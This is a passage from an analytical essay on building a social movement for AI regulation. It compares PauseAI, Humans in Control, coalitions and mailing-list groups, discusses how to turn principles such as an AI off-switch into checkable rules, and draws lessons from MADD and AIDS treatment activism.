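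McCarthy and Wolfson called MADD's campaign a *consensus movement*, one with wide support and little organized opposition. Police departments, schools and television stations could therefore help MADD without making enemies. Protecting children from chatbots has fairly similar support, and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which the journalist Julie Scelfo launched in 2024, has adopted MADD's style of name and its chapter structure. But a limit on the most capable AI models has powerful opponents, so a school that lent a room to campaigners for one would be taking sides.

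### AI groups with chapters

PauseAI comes closest to a federation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), its leaders reported a presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. Twelve national groups had taken part in its first coordinated campaign. About 300 people attended a protest in London in February 2026, the largest on AI safety up to that point. PauseAI had done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, whereas employing five professionals at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year.

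Its method of starting local groups resembles that of the Knights of Pythias. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with people in a city, travels there and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if the group's leader leaves. In Australia, one director spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. New volunteers there now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can come along to their first meeting.

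PauseAI's chapters run their own work but must accept a shared mission, public positions and code of conduct, and the global office can withdraw their right to use the name. The office was still gaining control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. Senior volunteers and chapter leads give input through an advisory council, while the paid executives answer to a board. This makes PauseAI more like a franchise than like the federations Skocpol and colleagues studied, whose chapters sent elected representatives to state and national meetings. A franchise can act faster, but members who dislike its direction can do little except leave.

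Even with these controls, keeping to one message is difficult. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other complaints about AI. A supporter who attended the London march said PauseAI's own speaker hadn't mentioned extinction.

The shared name causes a further problem because PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, accused the head of PauseAI US of repeated personal attacks and said he would give nothing to the global group while the two shared a name. An employee of PauseAI US defended confronting people who work for AI companies. Outsiders can't be expected to know which PauseAI they are reading about, and the global office has no power to discipline PauseAI US.

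PauseAI also shows why cheap chapters are useful in a funding crisis. In mid-2026 its global office had only enough money to last until October, although a new donation was expected to add about two months. A volunteer in Australia wrote that the Australian chapter would carry on even if the global structure stopped for a while.

Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, combines staff with chapters. Its paid organizers train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams, a structure organizers call a *snowflake*. The group is concentrating on states that will vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where a modest number of volunteers can question candidates in person. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The group said when it announced the change that it was too early to judge whether its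 volunteers would stay and build teams that could run without close supervision.

Humans First has a similar name but no connection to that structure, and it would have to organize the people at its protests into chapters before it could call them members. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, when she was a high school student. It grew through a network of young volunteers, about a thousand in some 30 countries by its own early counts, and later added professional staff who work on legislation.

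### AI groups with mailing lists

Signatures are far easier to collect than volunteers. In early 2026, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* claimed more than 200,000 signers for a call for binding rules on dangerous AI. It promised them updates and invited them to an online chat server. ParentsTogether, an American family advocacy group that has campaigned against harmful chatbots, has claimed more than three million members, mostly parents who follow it online or by email.

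These figures count *sign-ups*, people who once gave a name or an address. An *active member* has recently done something that takes effort, such as attending a meeting or visiting a legislator. Groups rarely publish their number of active members, which can be thousands of times smaller.

A large list is still valuable because organizers can use it to invite people to local meetings. If ParentsTogether's three million parents were spread evenly over the 435 US House districts, each district would have about 6,900. If one in 500 were willing to come to a meeting, that would be about 14 people per district, enough to start a chapter. The 30 PauseAI city groups counted by the Miami Herald could cover at most about 7 percent of districts. ParentsTogether would still need organizers to turn its list into chapters.

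### Coalitions

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has 50 or more member organizations, but it also has a chief executive and an executive director, so it is partly a staff-led group. It says its work includes coordinating policy across state, federal and international campaigns, testing messages, and bringing together countries other than the United States and China. An office like this can stop member groups from each sending legislators a different draft, but it can't order any of them to call their members.

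Some coalitions form around a single event. For a walkout on October 20, 2026, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partners, including the union National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Drawing on these groups' existing supporters was much faster than recruiting new ones. But most of the partners are progressive, so a conservative representative could easily dismiss the walkout. Humans in Control was also a partner, which may make it harder for that group to present itself as nonpartisan.

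In early 2025, the research project Data Center Watch counted 142 local groups in 24 states that opposed data centers. The Stop Data Centers Coalition, as its name suggests, is an effort to unite such opponents. A coalition could reach many town councils and state legislatures at once, but a local group may disband once its own fight is over. The coalition needs to give people a reason to help the next town, and a shared lawyer or noise expert could provide one.

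### Firebell, a membership without chapters

In *Memo* (2026), Katja Grace, who is known for surveys of AI researchers, proposed a group called Firebell that fits none of the three structures. People would join by endorsing a single statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. The statement had not yet been written in November 2026. Members would mainly "make noise" and recruit others. They could talk to friends over dinner, write to politicians, or ring bells, perhaps across a city at eight every night. A private forum would let them share ideas, and a leaderboard might show who had recruited the most people.

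Grace expected the single statement to limit drift in the message and make it easier to police. It would also keep costs very low. If every member, including new ones, recruited one person a month, 100 members would become 409,600 in a year (100 × 2¹²). No real group grows that fast for long, because members run out of receptive friends.

The Washingtonians are a discouraging precedent for a movement with few rules and no local officers, though they had no internet forum to hold them together. Firebell would also need to decide what members should do once everyone they know has heard the message. The simplest fix may be to refer its keenest recruiters to groups that have chapters.

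### How large are these groups?

The figures below are mostly the groups' own, and they count very different things.

| Group | Structure | Size | What the number counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Chapters under a central license | More than 15 countries | Places with an organized presence | Da Rui and Fournes, mid-2026 |
| PauseAI city groups | Chapters | 30 | Active local groups; Boise's had 10 volunteers | Miami Herald, 2026 |
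| Encode | Youth network with policy staff | About 1,000 | Young volunteers | Encode, early 2020s |
| ControlAI | Staff-led | Over 200,000 | Signatures | ControlAI, early 2026 |
| ParentsTogether | Staff-led | Over 3 million | Mostly online and email followers | ParentsTogether, mid-2020s |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Coalition with staff | 50 or more | Organizations | Pro-Human AI Coalition, 2026 |
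| Walkout to Freeze AI | Coalition for one event | 22 | Partner organizations | Irreplaceable, October 2026 |
| Firebell | Proposed membership network | None yet | | Grace, November 2026 |

The threshold for Skocpol's associations was one percent of American adults, which would now be about 2.7 million people. Only ParentsTogether meets it, and only if sign-ups are counted.

### Combining the structures

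A campaign can combine structures or change them over time. For a parents' campaign, it is probably most practical to start with a coalition, because schools and churches can bring people to a hearing this year. A few professionals can draft and track the bill. Meanwhile, organizers can start chapters in the 20 or 30 districts whose representatives are undecided and reach the rest of the country through the mailing list.

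Organizing through chapters is slower than running everything from one office, but chapters sometimes spread quickly. GASP had 56 chapters within three years of its founding, and MADD had hundreds within about five, but both drew on a grievance that people already felt.

Whichever structure it chooses, a campaign can usually spot problems early. In a federation, the first warning sign is that paid staff still start nearly all new chapters after the first year, which means volunteers are not learning to organize. Another is that few chapters have survived a change of leader. A chapter that has never had a second leader may be little more than one energetic person.

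A staff-led group should worry if its mailing list keeps growing while fewer people respond when asked to phone or visit a legislator. The group can also check with legislators' staff. One Australian volunteer for PauseAI was told at a first meeting that no constituent had ever raised AI with that politician, though polls at the time showed widespread concern. If an aide in a target district says the same after a year of emails, the group has not persuaded its readers there to contact their legislator.

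Partners that withdraw from a coalition usually do so without resigning. They send a junior employee to meetings, then stop sending anyone, but leave their logo on the website. The coalition's director can spot this early by asking each partner when it last mentioned the campaign to its own members.

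## Agreeing on the demand

Coalition partners who agree that AI needs more control may still want different laws. A church might want to ban chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers, while a PauseAI chapter wants to halt the largest training runs. A demand as vague as "make AI safe" will keep both in the coalition, but it gives legislators no specific proposal to vote on and lets companies claim they already comply.

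A workable demand usually has four parts:

1. A named decision-maker who can grant it, such as a committee chair, a governor or a company's board.
2. A change that an outsider can check.
3. A benefit that supporters recognize in their own lives.
4. A first step that the campaign could win within a year or two.

Gun control groups began by demanding handgun bans they couldn't win, and few voters could see what the consumer agency would do for them. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill to protect minors from companion chatbots, is easier for voters to picture and easier to pass. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Youth Online Safety*, more than 60 organizations supported the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in spring 2026. Senators risk little by voting for a bill in committee, as House members did in their early votes for the consumer agency, but the vote puts them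 on record.

### Turning a principle into a rule

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for an off-switch that lets human operators promptly shut down powerful AI systems. Most people would agree with this demand, but a company could claim that a power cable meets it. The version below uses invented numbers.

| In the declaration | What a company could say | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI systems" | Ours isn't powerful | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
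| "Must have mechanisms" | We have one, though we've never tried it | An outside auditor orders a shutdown twice a year, without warning |
| "Promptly" | A day is prompt | Every copy on the company's computers stops within five minutes |
| No decision-maker | Nobody has asked us | Congress passes the rule, and a federal agency publishes the results and fines companies that fail |

The rewritten rule is narrower than the principle. It doesn't cover stolen copies, and a company may work on passing the test while neglecting other ways it could lose control. Campaigners can keep the principle as a statement of purpose, but they need the rule when they talk to a committee.

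The groups could start by demanding a kill switch. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports one for models that "go rogue," according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Companies could accept this demand in public and then lobby over the details, such as who runs the test and what happens after a failure.

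### Can a weak group win because its aim is legitimate?

Olson expected consumers and other dispersed groups to lose because they are hard to organize, but Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues that they often win. Their main difficulty, according to Trumbull, is *legitimation*, or convincing legislators that their aims deserve more weight than the industry's. They do this through what Trumbull calls *legitimacy coalitions*, unlikely alliances of activists, regulators and some companies. The allies share a story that connects their demand to a wider public interest, usually protecting people from harm or giving more people access to something.

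Such alliances probably work because politicians need a respectable reason for their votes. A legislator can call activists uninformed if they are the only ones who want a rule, but when a regulator and one of the companies want it too, the other companies look as if they are only defending their profits.

American drug policy is one of Trumbull's cases, and its best-known episode fits the argument. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly about high prices. The resulting bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Then newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed the bill that autumn without a dissenting vote. The law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked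 before selling it. Patients had no large organization pushing for the law, but they had a senator, a trusted regulator and academic drug experts who had testified for better evidence.

One objection to using this case as proof is that thalidomide might have produced a law even without a coalition. Another is that Congress dropped Kefauver's plan to lower prices by making companies license their patents to competitors. Affordable medicine is a legitimate aim too, so this part of the outcome seems to fit Olson's theory better, with the industry keeping what it valued most.

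Legitimacy is also hard to measure before the vote, and if winning is the only sign that an aim was legitimate, the theory explains nothing. Some of the winners may also not have been weak. Trumbull's other leading example is European farm policy, which economists often describe as a victory of organized farmers over dispersed consumers.

One way to judge a demand's legitimacy in advance is to see whether opponents attack its aim or only the means. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from the aim to the means. Early that month, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax," but on September 29 he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the leading AI executives. The accord was voluntary, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so the dispute was now largely about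 whether rules should be binding.

Activists also had the kind of allies Trumbull describes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month urging the industry to slow down. In an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked frontier developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. But an alliance like this can let companies write the rules, so activists need to know before negotiations start what they would refuse.

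### What campaigners asked for in 2026

*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Pro-Human AI Declaration has 33 principles. Signers agree only with their "spirit." In September, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter with a shorter list of minimum safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). In October, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) reported four top goals of a youth-led group.

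| Subject | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Letter to Senate leaders | Youth-led group's top goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it; outside review before development of hard-to-control systems | Binding government standards and compulsory independent audits | Prevent catastrophic risk |
| Children and product design | Chatbot tests before release; no exploiting children's emotional attachment | Child chatbot rules "deserve Congress's attention" but aren't part of the minimum | Design that helps and protects people |
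| Fakes | Labels on realistic AI-made content | Nothing | Protection against digital fakes |
| Work and wealth | Share prosperity broadly; no AI monopolies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Liability | Developers liable for defects; criminal penalties for some executives | Nothing | Nothing |
| State laws | Nothing | States may go further than Congress | States may pass their own laws |
| Data centers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

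The declaration covers the most subjects and is the hardest to enforce. A legislature could ban legal personhood for AI almost as the declaration words it, but nobody could check whether AI development is "creating authentic value." One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the clauses on liability and competition would need more detail. That note appears with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely voters. In the poll, 80 percent preferred a summary of the declaration's approach and 10 percent preferred fast progress with few rules. That summary combined privacy, children's safety and corporate accountability, so the result doesn't indicate which of them people wanted.

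The Senate letter meets the criteria better because it has named recipients and a demand for audits, which a bill either requires or doesn't. But parents may struggle to see what an audit of a frontier model would do for them. The youth group Design It For Us makes more specific demands in its petition *Tell Congress*. It asks for auditors inside frontier companies and a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and it wants Congress to act before 2027.

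Guardrails Action chose candidates as the decision-makers to pressure. Its letter, reported by Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, warned them of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. Such a threat is most useful when it commits candidates to a particular bill, because nearly all candidates can say they favor safety.

All three platforms in the table omit data centers, the AI issue that voters seem to take most personally. A moratorium on building them meets all four criteria. A town council can grant it, anybody can see whether construction has stopped, and neighbors get a quieter street. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* reported in 2026 that dozens of cities, towns and counties had enacted one. Legislators in at least 12 states had proposed statewide versions, and Maine's legislature had passed one,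 but the governor vetoed it.

Jacobin presents a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control of AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, similarly argued at a rally outside a construction site that there should be no more approvals until there are federal guardrails, according to NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. This strategy works only if neighbors hold out for the guardrails. In July, Trump expanded a voluntary pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*). Neighbors who mainly care about their bills might accept such a deal and drop the demand for guardrails.

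A ban on superintelligence addresses the largest danger most directly but meets the fewest criteria. Somebody would have to decide when "broad scientific consensus" exists, and inspectors would need a definition of "superintelligence" that they can apply before anyone has built it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 69 percent agreed with the declaration's ban and 9 percent disagreed. Far fewer chose a halt in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered other options. The questions differ, but the results suggest that many people would accept a ban even though it isn't their first choice.

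Politicians may have noticed. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that none of the potential Democratic presidential candidates it asked gave a direct answer about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI pause.

Supporters of a pause who are told to ask for less can fairly reply that modest demands can fail too. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire auditors, but leading AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Demanding a pause may even make audits look moderate, though it could also let the industry describe every smaller rule as a step toward prohibition.

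### Should the coalition be broad?

Campaigners disagree about whether anger over jobs, children and data centers can help win rules against catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* set out the main positions in spring 2026. Alex McCoy, then head of the left-wing coalition at Humans First, and John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, argued for breadth. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposed building a popular movement at all. The case for breadth has four premises:

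1. The industry has more money and influence than the safety movement will ever have, so the movement needs allies with power of their own.
2. People organize over harms they feel now. McCoy expects those hit hardest to fight hardest.
3. Those harms and catastrophic risk have a common source. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers the "symptoms," and unaccountable executives and investors the disease.
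4. People who join over a symptom will therefore support demands aimed at the disease.

Leicht responds to the first premise by arguing that the safety field already has valuable assets in its expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. Sherman's own career illustrates the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he called burning down the AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

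Leicht also doubts that the demands people organize over, such as data center moratoriums and child safety laws, make good policy. His main objection is to the fourth premise. He argues that a coalition trying to satisfy everybody becomes an "omnicause" and will drop catastrophic risk when it has to bargain.

McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, that organized groups will decide what the law contains, and that the safety field's concerns will certainly be missing if it stays out. Transformer's article adds that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so there may be little to lose. Leicht concedes that a huge gap in understanding separates insiders from everyone else, and says he has no solution.

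Both sides could be right about different stages. Let P₁ be the chance that a narrow campaign gets its law, P₂ the chance that a broad coalition gets one, and k the chance that the catastrophic-risk clause survives the bargaining. For somebody who cares only about that clause, breadth is better if

P₂ × k > P₁

Suppose a narrow campaign has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a broad one has a 30 percent chance. The broad campaign is the better choice if the clause survives more than one time in six. But if breadth also damages the field's credibility, later campaigns become less likely to succeed, and the clause has to survive more often than that to justify the broad campaign.

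The available evidence concerns platforms more than laws. The Senate letter gives catastrophic and existential risk a central place, and the youth group lists preventing catastrophic risk first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combined "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" in one message, according to *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026). None of them has dropped catastrophic risk so far. However, it is easy to keep the subject in a letter, and Leicht's prediction is about what happens when partners have to bargain over clauses.

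The signatures are less encouraging for McCoy. The Future of Life Institute joined worker organizations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, in a letter about AI in the workplace, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFL-CIO institute had signed the declaration, but neither it nor any union was among the 20 groups on the Senate letter. They may not have been invited. If they were invited and declined, that would support Leicht, because safety groups would be backing labor's demands without getting the same help in return.

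Better evidence would come from following people and clauses over time:

- Do people who joined over a data center or a chatbot later do something costly about frontier models, such as visiting a legislator? A group could randomly choose which half of these members to invite to a hearing on frontier audits, then see whether the invitation brings more of them than would have come anyway.
- Does the catastrophic-risk clause survive from the platform to the bill and then the law? Comparing bills with broad and narrow support would help, though broad coalitions may choose easier bills.
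- Do partners stay after they win their own demand? Leicht would gain support if parents' groups left as soon as the GUARD Act passed.
- Do legislators trust safety experts less after seeing them beside populist allies? Interviews with congressional staff before and after a joint campaign could show this.

Until such evidence exists, the safest arrangement is probably a broad coalition with a short list of terms that no partner will trade away. For example, partners could agree in writing not to endorse any federal AI law that doesn't require independent audits. Asking them to sign would also show early which groups won't commit to those terms.

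Groups may find it easiest to agree on opposing *preemption*, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Demand Progress organized more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, against a House bill that they said would stop states from regulating AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), whose priorities include tests for bias and strong privacy rules, also opposes preemption by Congress. Each group can join to protect the state laws it cares about, without agreeing with the others on which risk matters most.

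### The case against the demands

A well-organized campaign can still demand a bad law. One objection to safety rules is that they delay benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and argued that patients lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless drugs. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries. Delaying better AI medicine could similarly cause deaths that nobody can trace to the delay.

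Children may also lose something if they are kept off chatbots. OpenAI argues that teenagers will be less prepared for adult life if they don't practice with AI, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* reports that teenagers said chatbots could help when they can't easily reach a psychologist, and it raises concerns about bans that remove this support without replacing it. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest, but the teenagers don't, and their experience is a reason to prefer tests and design rules over a ban for all minors.

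For a halt on frontier models, the size of the danger matters more. Suppose a halt delayed treatments that would have saved 50,000 lives. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 1 in 160,000 would save as many lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Supporters would still have to show that the halt reduces the risk at all, because arithmetic with stakes this large can make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

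Companies also complain about having to follow a different law in every state. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for one "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state rules. Laws that differ only in strictness are a smaller problem than this suggests, because a company can usually meet the strictest one everywhere. Laws conflict when one state requires what another forbids, for example if one ordered companies to keep minors' chat logs for investigators and another ordered them to delete the logs.

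The Senate letter proposes a federal minimum that states can exceed. This would protect stronger state laws but wouldn't remove conflicts between state laws. Campaigners could reduce those conflicts by giving legislators in different states the same definitions and reporting forms. They should also be ready to say how strong a federal law would have to be for them to accept preemption, since companies may offer nothing unless they get it.

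Rules can also help the largest firms. If an audit costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it, while one with $10 million spends 20 percent. Similarly, the agreement on data center power costs favors companies that can pay for infrastructure in advance, according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal*. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training would exempt most small developers from audits, but it wouldn't help a new company that wants to build a frontier model. Campaigners who favor audits have to accept that disadvantage or ask the government to pay for a newcomer's first audit.

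The hardest objection to a pause is competition with China. The White House considers a lead in AI strategically important, and if only American companies stopped, others could catch up and might take fewer precautions. A short pause might not erase an existing lead, but it would shrink it. The best reply is to seek limits that cover both countries. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails," according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Such talk is far from a treaty that inspectors could verify, so a campaign for a pause has to say whether American companies should stop before China agrees.

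The objection is much weaker against the narrower demands. Testing a children's chatbot for its response to suicidal users gives China no obvious advantage, and an off-switch drill twice a year would take a frontier developer very little time.

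## Gaining technical standing: what patient advocates did

A parent who asks a legislature to require chatbot tests will eventually face an engineer who says the tests won't work, and will need an answer or an ally who has one. AIDS patients had the same problem in the late 1980s, when officials and academic researchers decided which drugs they could take and how to test them. Sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) traces how some patients and their friends went from protesting outside federal buildings to sitting on the committees that planned the research.

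### What the patients objected to

In a *placebo-controlled trial*, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, or dummy pill, usually without knowing which. The first large trial of AZT, which became the first approved AIDS drug, worked this way. Unless enough patients on the placebo died, the trial could not show that AZT kept people alive. Some participants rebelled. In Miami they opened the capsules and tasted them to find out which they had, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some AZT.

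Patients also objected to how slowly the government tested other treatments. In 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran the main federal AIDS drug trials, to recommend inhaled pentamidine, which seemed to prevent a deadly pneumonia. Fauci refused because nobody had shown that it worked. Patients and doctors in New York and a group of doctors in San Francisco tested it themselves, and in 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. It was the first drug the agency approved solely on data from community research.

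### From protest to a seat

On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Many belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. Some lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo." Police arrested about 200 people. ACT UP's New York chapter had prepared its members with a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs and what it should change. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they raised a few priorities instead of presenting their longer list of demands.

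Few of the activists had scientific training. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, did, and she taught new members. Mark Harrington, a writer, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for the group. Activists often began by studying a single trial that researchers had invited patients to join, then went on to learn the biology and the FDA's rules. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it made sense.

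At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, the New York chapter handed out a research agenda that called for looser entry rules and for trials that didn't need deaths to prove a drug worked. Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for the federal trials, was almost afraid to approach the men in muscle shirts and earrings who had brought it. She disagreed with much of the document but found parts so sensible that she took it back to her colleagues. She later invited activists to join the statisticians' working group.

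Activists also proposed a "parallel track," which would give an experimental drug to patients who couldn't join its trial. Researchers worried that nobody would enroll in a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that patients who joined only to get the drug were already cheating, which spoiled the data, and that willing volunteers would produce better science. Fauci came to agree and backed the plan.

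The last step was to gain a vote on what to study. In late 1989 activists walked uninvited into a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal research network. Officials offered them a separate advisory body, but they wanted places on the committees that chose which trials to fund. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and police arrested 82. After a year of pressure, Fauci overrode the reluctant researchers and opened all the network's meetings. Twenty-two community representatives each got a regular seat on one of its committees, which included the executive committee.

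### Why researchers listened

Joubert's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* summarizes four tactics that Epstein identified in a 1995 article. Activists learned the language of medicine, presented themselves as the voice of all patients, tied moral arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in existing disputes among experts.

The third tactic worked well in debates over who could join trials. Black and Latino patients made up 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but only 20 percent of participants in the federal network's trials. Activists could argue that broader trials would be fairer and also show how the drugs worked in more kinds of patients.

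The activists' most important move was probably to take sides in an argument that researchers were already having. Biostatisticians such as David Byar already thought that many trial entry rules were needlessly narrow, and cancer researchers already used several of the methods that activists wanted. Activists gave that side enough support to win, which is much easier than overturning a consensus. They also changed their own minds. Jim Eigo, who helped devise the parallel track, had once seen no need for placebos at all, but came to accept them in short trials that could quickly answer an important question.

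Researchers also needed patients' cooperation. A trial fails if too few people enroll or if participants secretly take other drugs. One New York site screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found only three who qualified. Activists knew which trials patients would join and could encourage or discourage enrollment.

Their claim to speak for everyone with AIDS was weaker. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter, 80 percent were men and 78 percent were white. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later said, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists."

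### The split between protesters and negotiators

Committee seats divided the movement. Members who held them spent their time on trial design and spoke in acronyms that other members couldn't follow. Many women and people of color wanted to discuss access to health care as well as new drugs. Members of the New York chapter's women's caucus had staged a sit-in just to get a meeting with federal officials. In December 1990, they ran into the chapter's drug experts in a hotel lobby, who were on their way to socialize with the same officials.

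Some of the women proposed a six-month moratorium on meetings with the government. This bewildered the drug experts, who had fought for years to be included in those meetings. The core of their committee soon left to form the Treatment Action Group. Chapters in San Francisco, Chicago and Portland also split.

Each side lost something it needed, because protests had given officials a reason to negotiate, and the negotiators had turned the protesters' anger into rules an agency could adopt. Epstein found that the experts' ties to the wider movement had weakened badly by 1992, although the experts still wrote about treatments for the gay press and newsletters.

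### When an organized group wants less precaution

Most of these reforms got drugs to patients sooner and on weaker evidence. In 1991 FDA advisers agreed to judge AIDS drugs partly by their effect on CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. They voted five to two that July to recommend ddI. The next year the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a promising drug while it finishes the studies, and used it for a related drug, ddC.

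Conservatives who wanted to weaken the FDA were pleased, while consumer groups and liberals such as Representative Henry Waxman opposed people they usually defended. Delaney had personal reasons to favor letting patients choose. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, an earlier experimental treatment had cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he considered that a fair deal.

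By 1994 some activists were having second thoughts about fast approval. Follow-up of one large trial had found that people who took AZT early lived no longer than those who took it later, and CD4 counts looked like a poor guide to whether a drug would save lives. Members of the Treatment Action Group complained that companies were neglecting the studies they had promised and that patients had to "take the drug company's word for it." They wanted the next class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, tested in trials of as many as 5,000 people. Project Inform and many other groups defended fast approval. The fast procedure had let through some mediocre drugs, but the FDA also used it to approve the first protease inhibitor in December 1995, and combinations that included such drugs soon cut AIDS deaths sharply.

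People with incurable diseases could become a similar constituency for faster AI, because many expect it to find cures. They have a diagnosis, a deadline and organizations that already lobby. Suppose a faster pace would bring AI-designed treatments forward by a year. Let m be a patient's chance of dying of the disease during that year, c the chance that the earlier treatment would save them, and r the added risk that AI kills everyone. A patient who thinks only of survival should prefer speed if

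m × c > r

If m is 20 percent, c is 10 percent and r is 1 percent, the patient gains, because m × c is 2 percent, which is more than r. For a healthy person whose m is 0.1 percent, m × c is only 0.01 percent, which is less than r, so that person should prefer to wait. These numbers are invented, and the real dispute is over r, but two reasonable people could agree on r and still want opposite policies.

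AIDS patients who took an unproven drug mainly risked their own health. Patients who successfully push for faster development of frontier models would also put everyone else at risk, so their consent justifies much less. They still deserve to be taken seriously, and a safety campaign would be wise to talk to them before the industry does. For example, it could propose exempting specialized drug-design tools and ask patient groups how long a delay they would accept for an audit of a general-purpose model.

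### Do disease advocates help only themselves?

Patient groups also compete for research money. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied federal funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Diseases with strong advocacy organizations gained millions of dollars, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012).

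The campaigns also changed how officials divided the whole budget. The Society Pages explains that policymakers came to see patients, rather than researchers, as the beneficiaries of the funding. This made it seem natural to compare each disease's funding with its death toll, which could benefit a deadly disease even if it had few advocates.

But officials also began to weigh how deserving the patients seemed. Best said in a press release quoted by Healio (2012) that lung cancer and liver disease lost out because of stigma, and that pancreatic cancer patients often die too soon to tell their stories. The NIH budget was growing rapidly in those years, so one disease could gain funding without another losing any, but competition might be harsher under a flat budget.

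Advocates may have organized around diseases where research was already promising, so the funding pattern doesn't prove that lobbying caused the gains. A study of rare diseases, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, also linked lobbying to greater support in Congress but has the same weakness.

If a government funded research on AI harms in this way, targets of sexual deepfakes might lose out because many want to avoid publicity. Research on catastrophic risk would do worst if funding depended on past deaths, because there would be none to count until it was too late. Its advocates should argue for a measure that includes probable future harm, and should do so before officials choose a different one.

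The National Breast Cancer Coalition, founded in 1991, asked Congress for an extra $300 million for research. Budget rules prevented Congress from moving military money into domestic programs, so supporters put $210 million for breast cancer research into the Defense Department's 1993 budget. In the resulting program, survivors vote alongside scientists on the panels that review research proposals. The coalition runs courses in biology and statistics to prepare advocates for this work.

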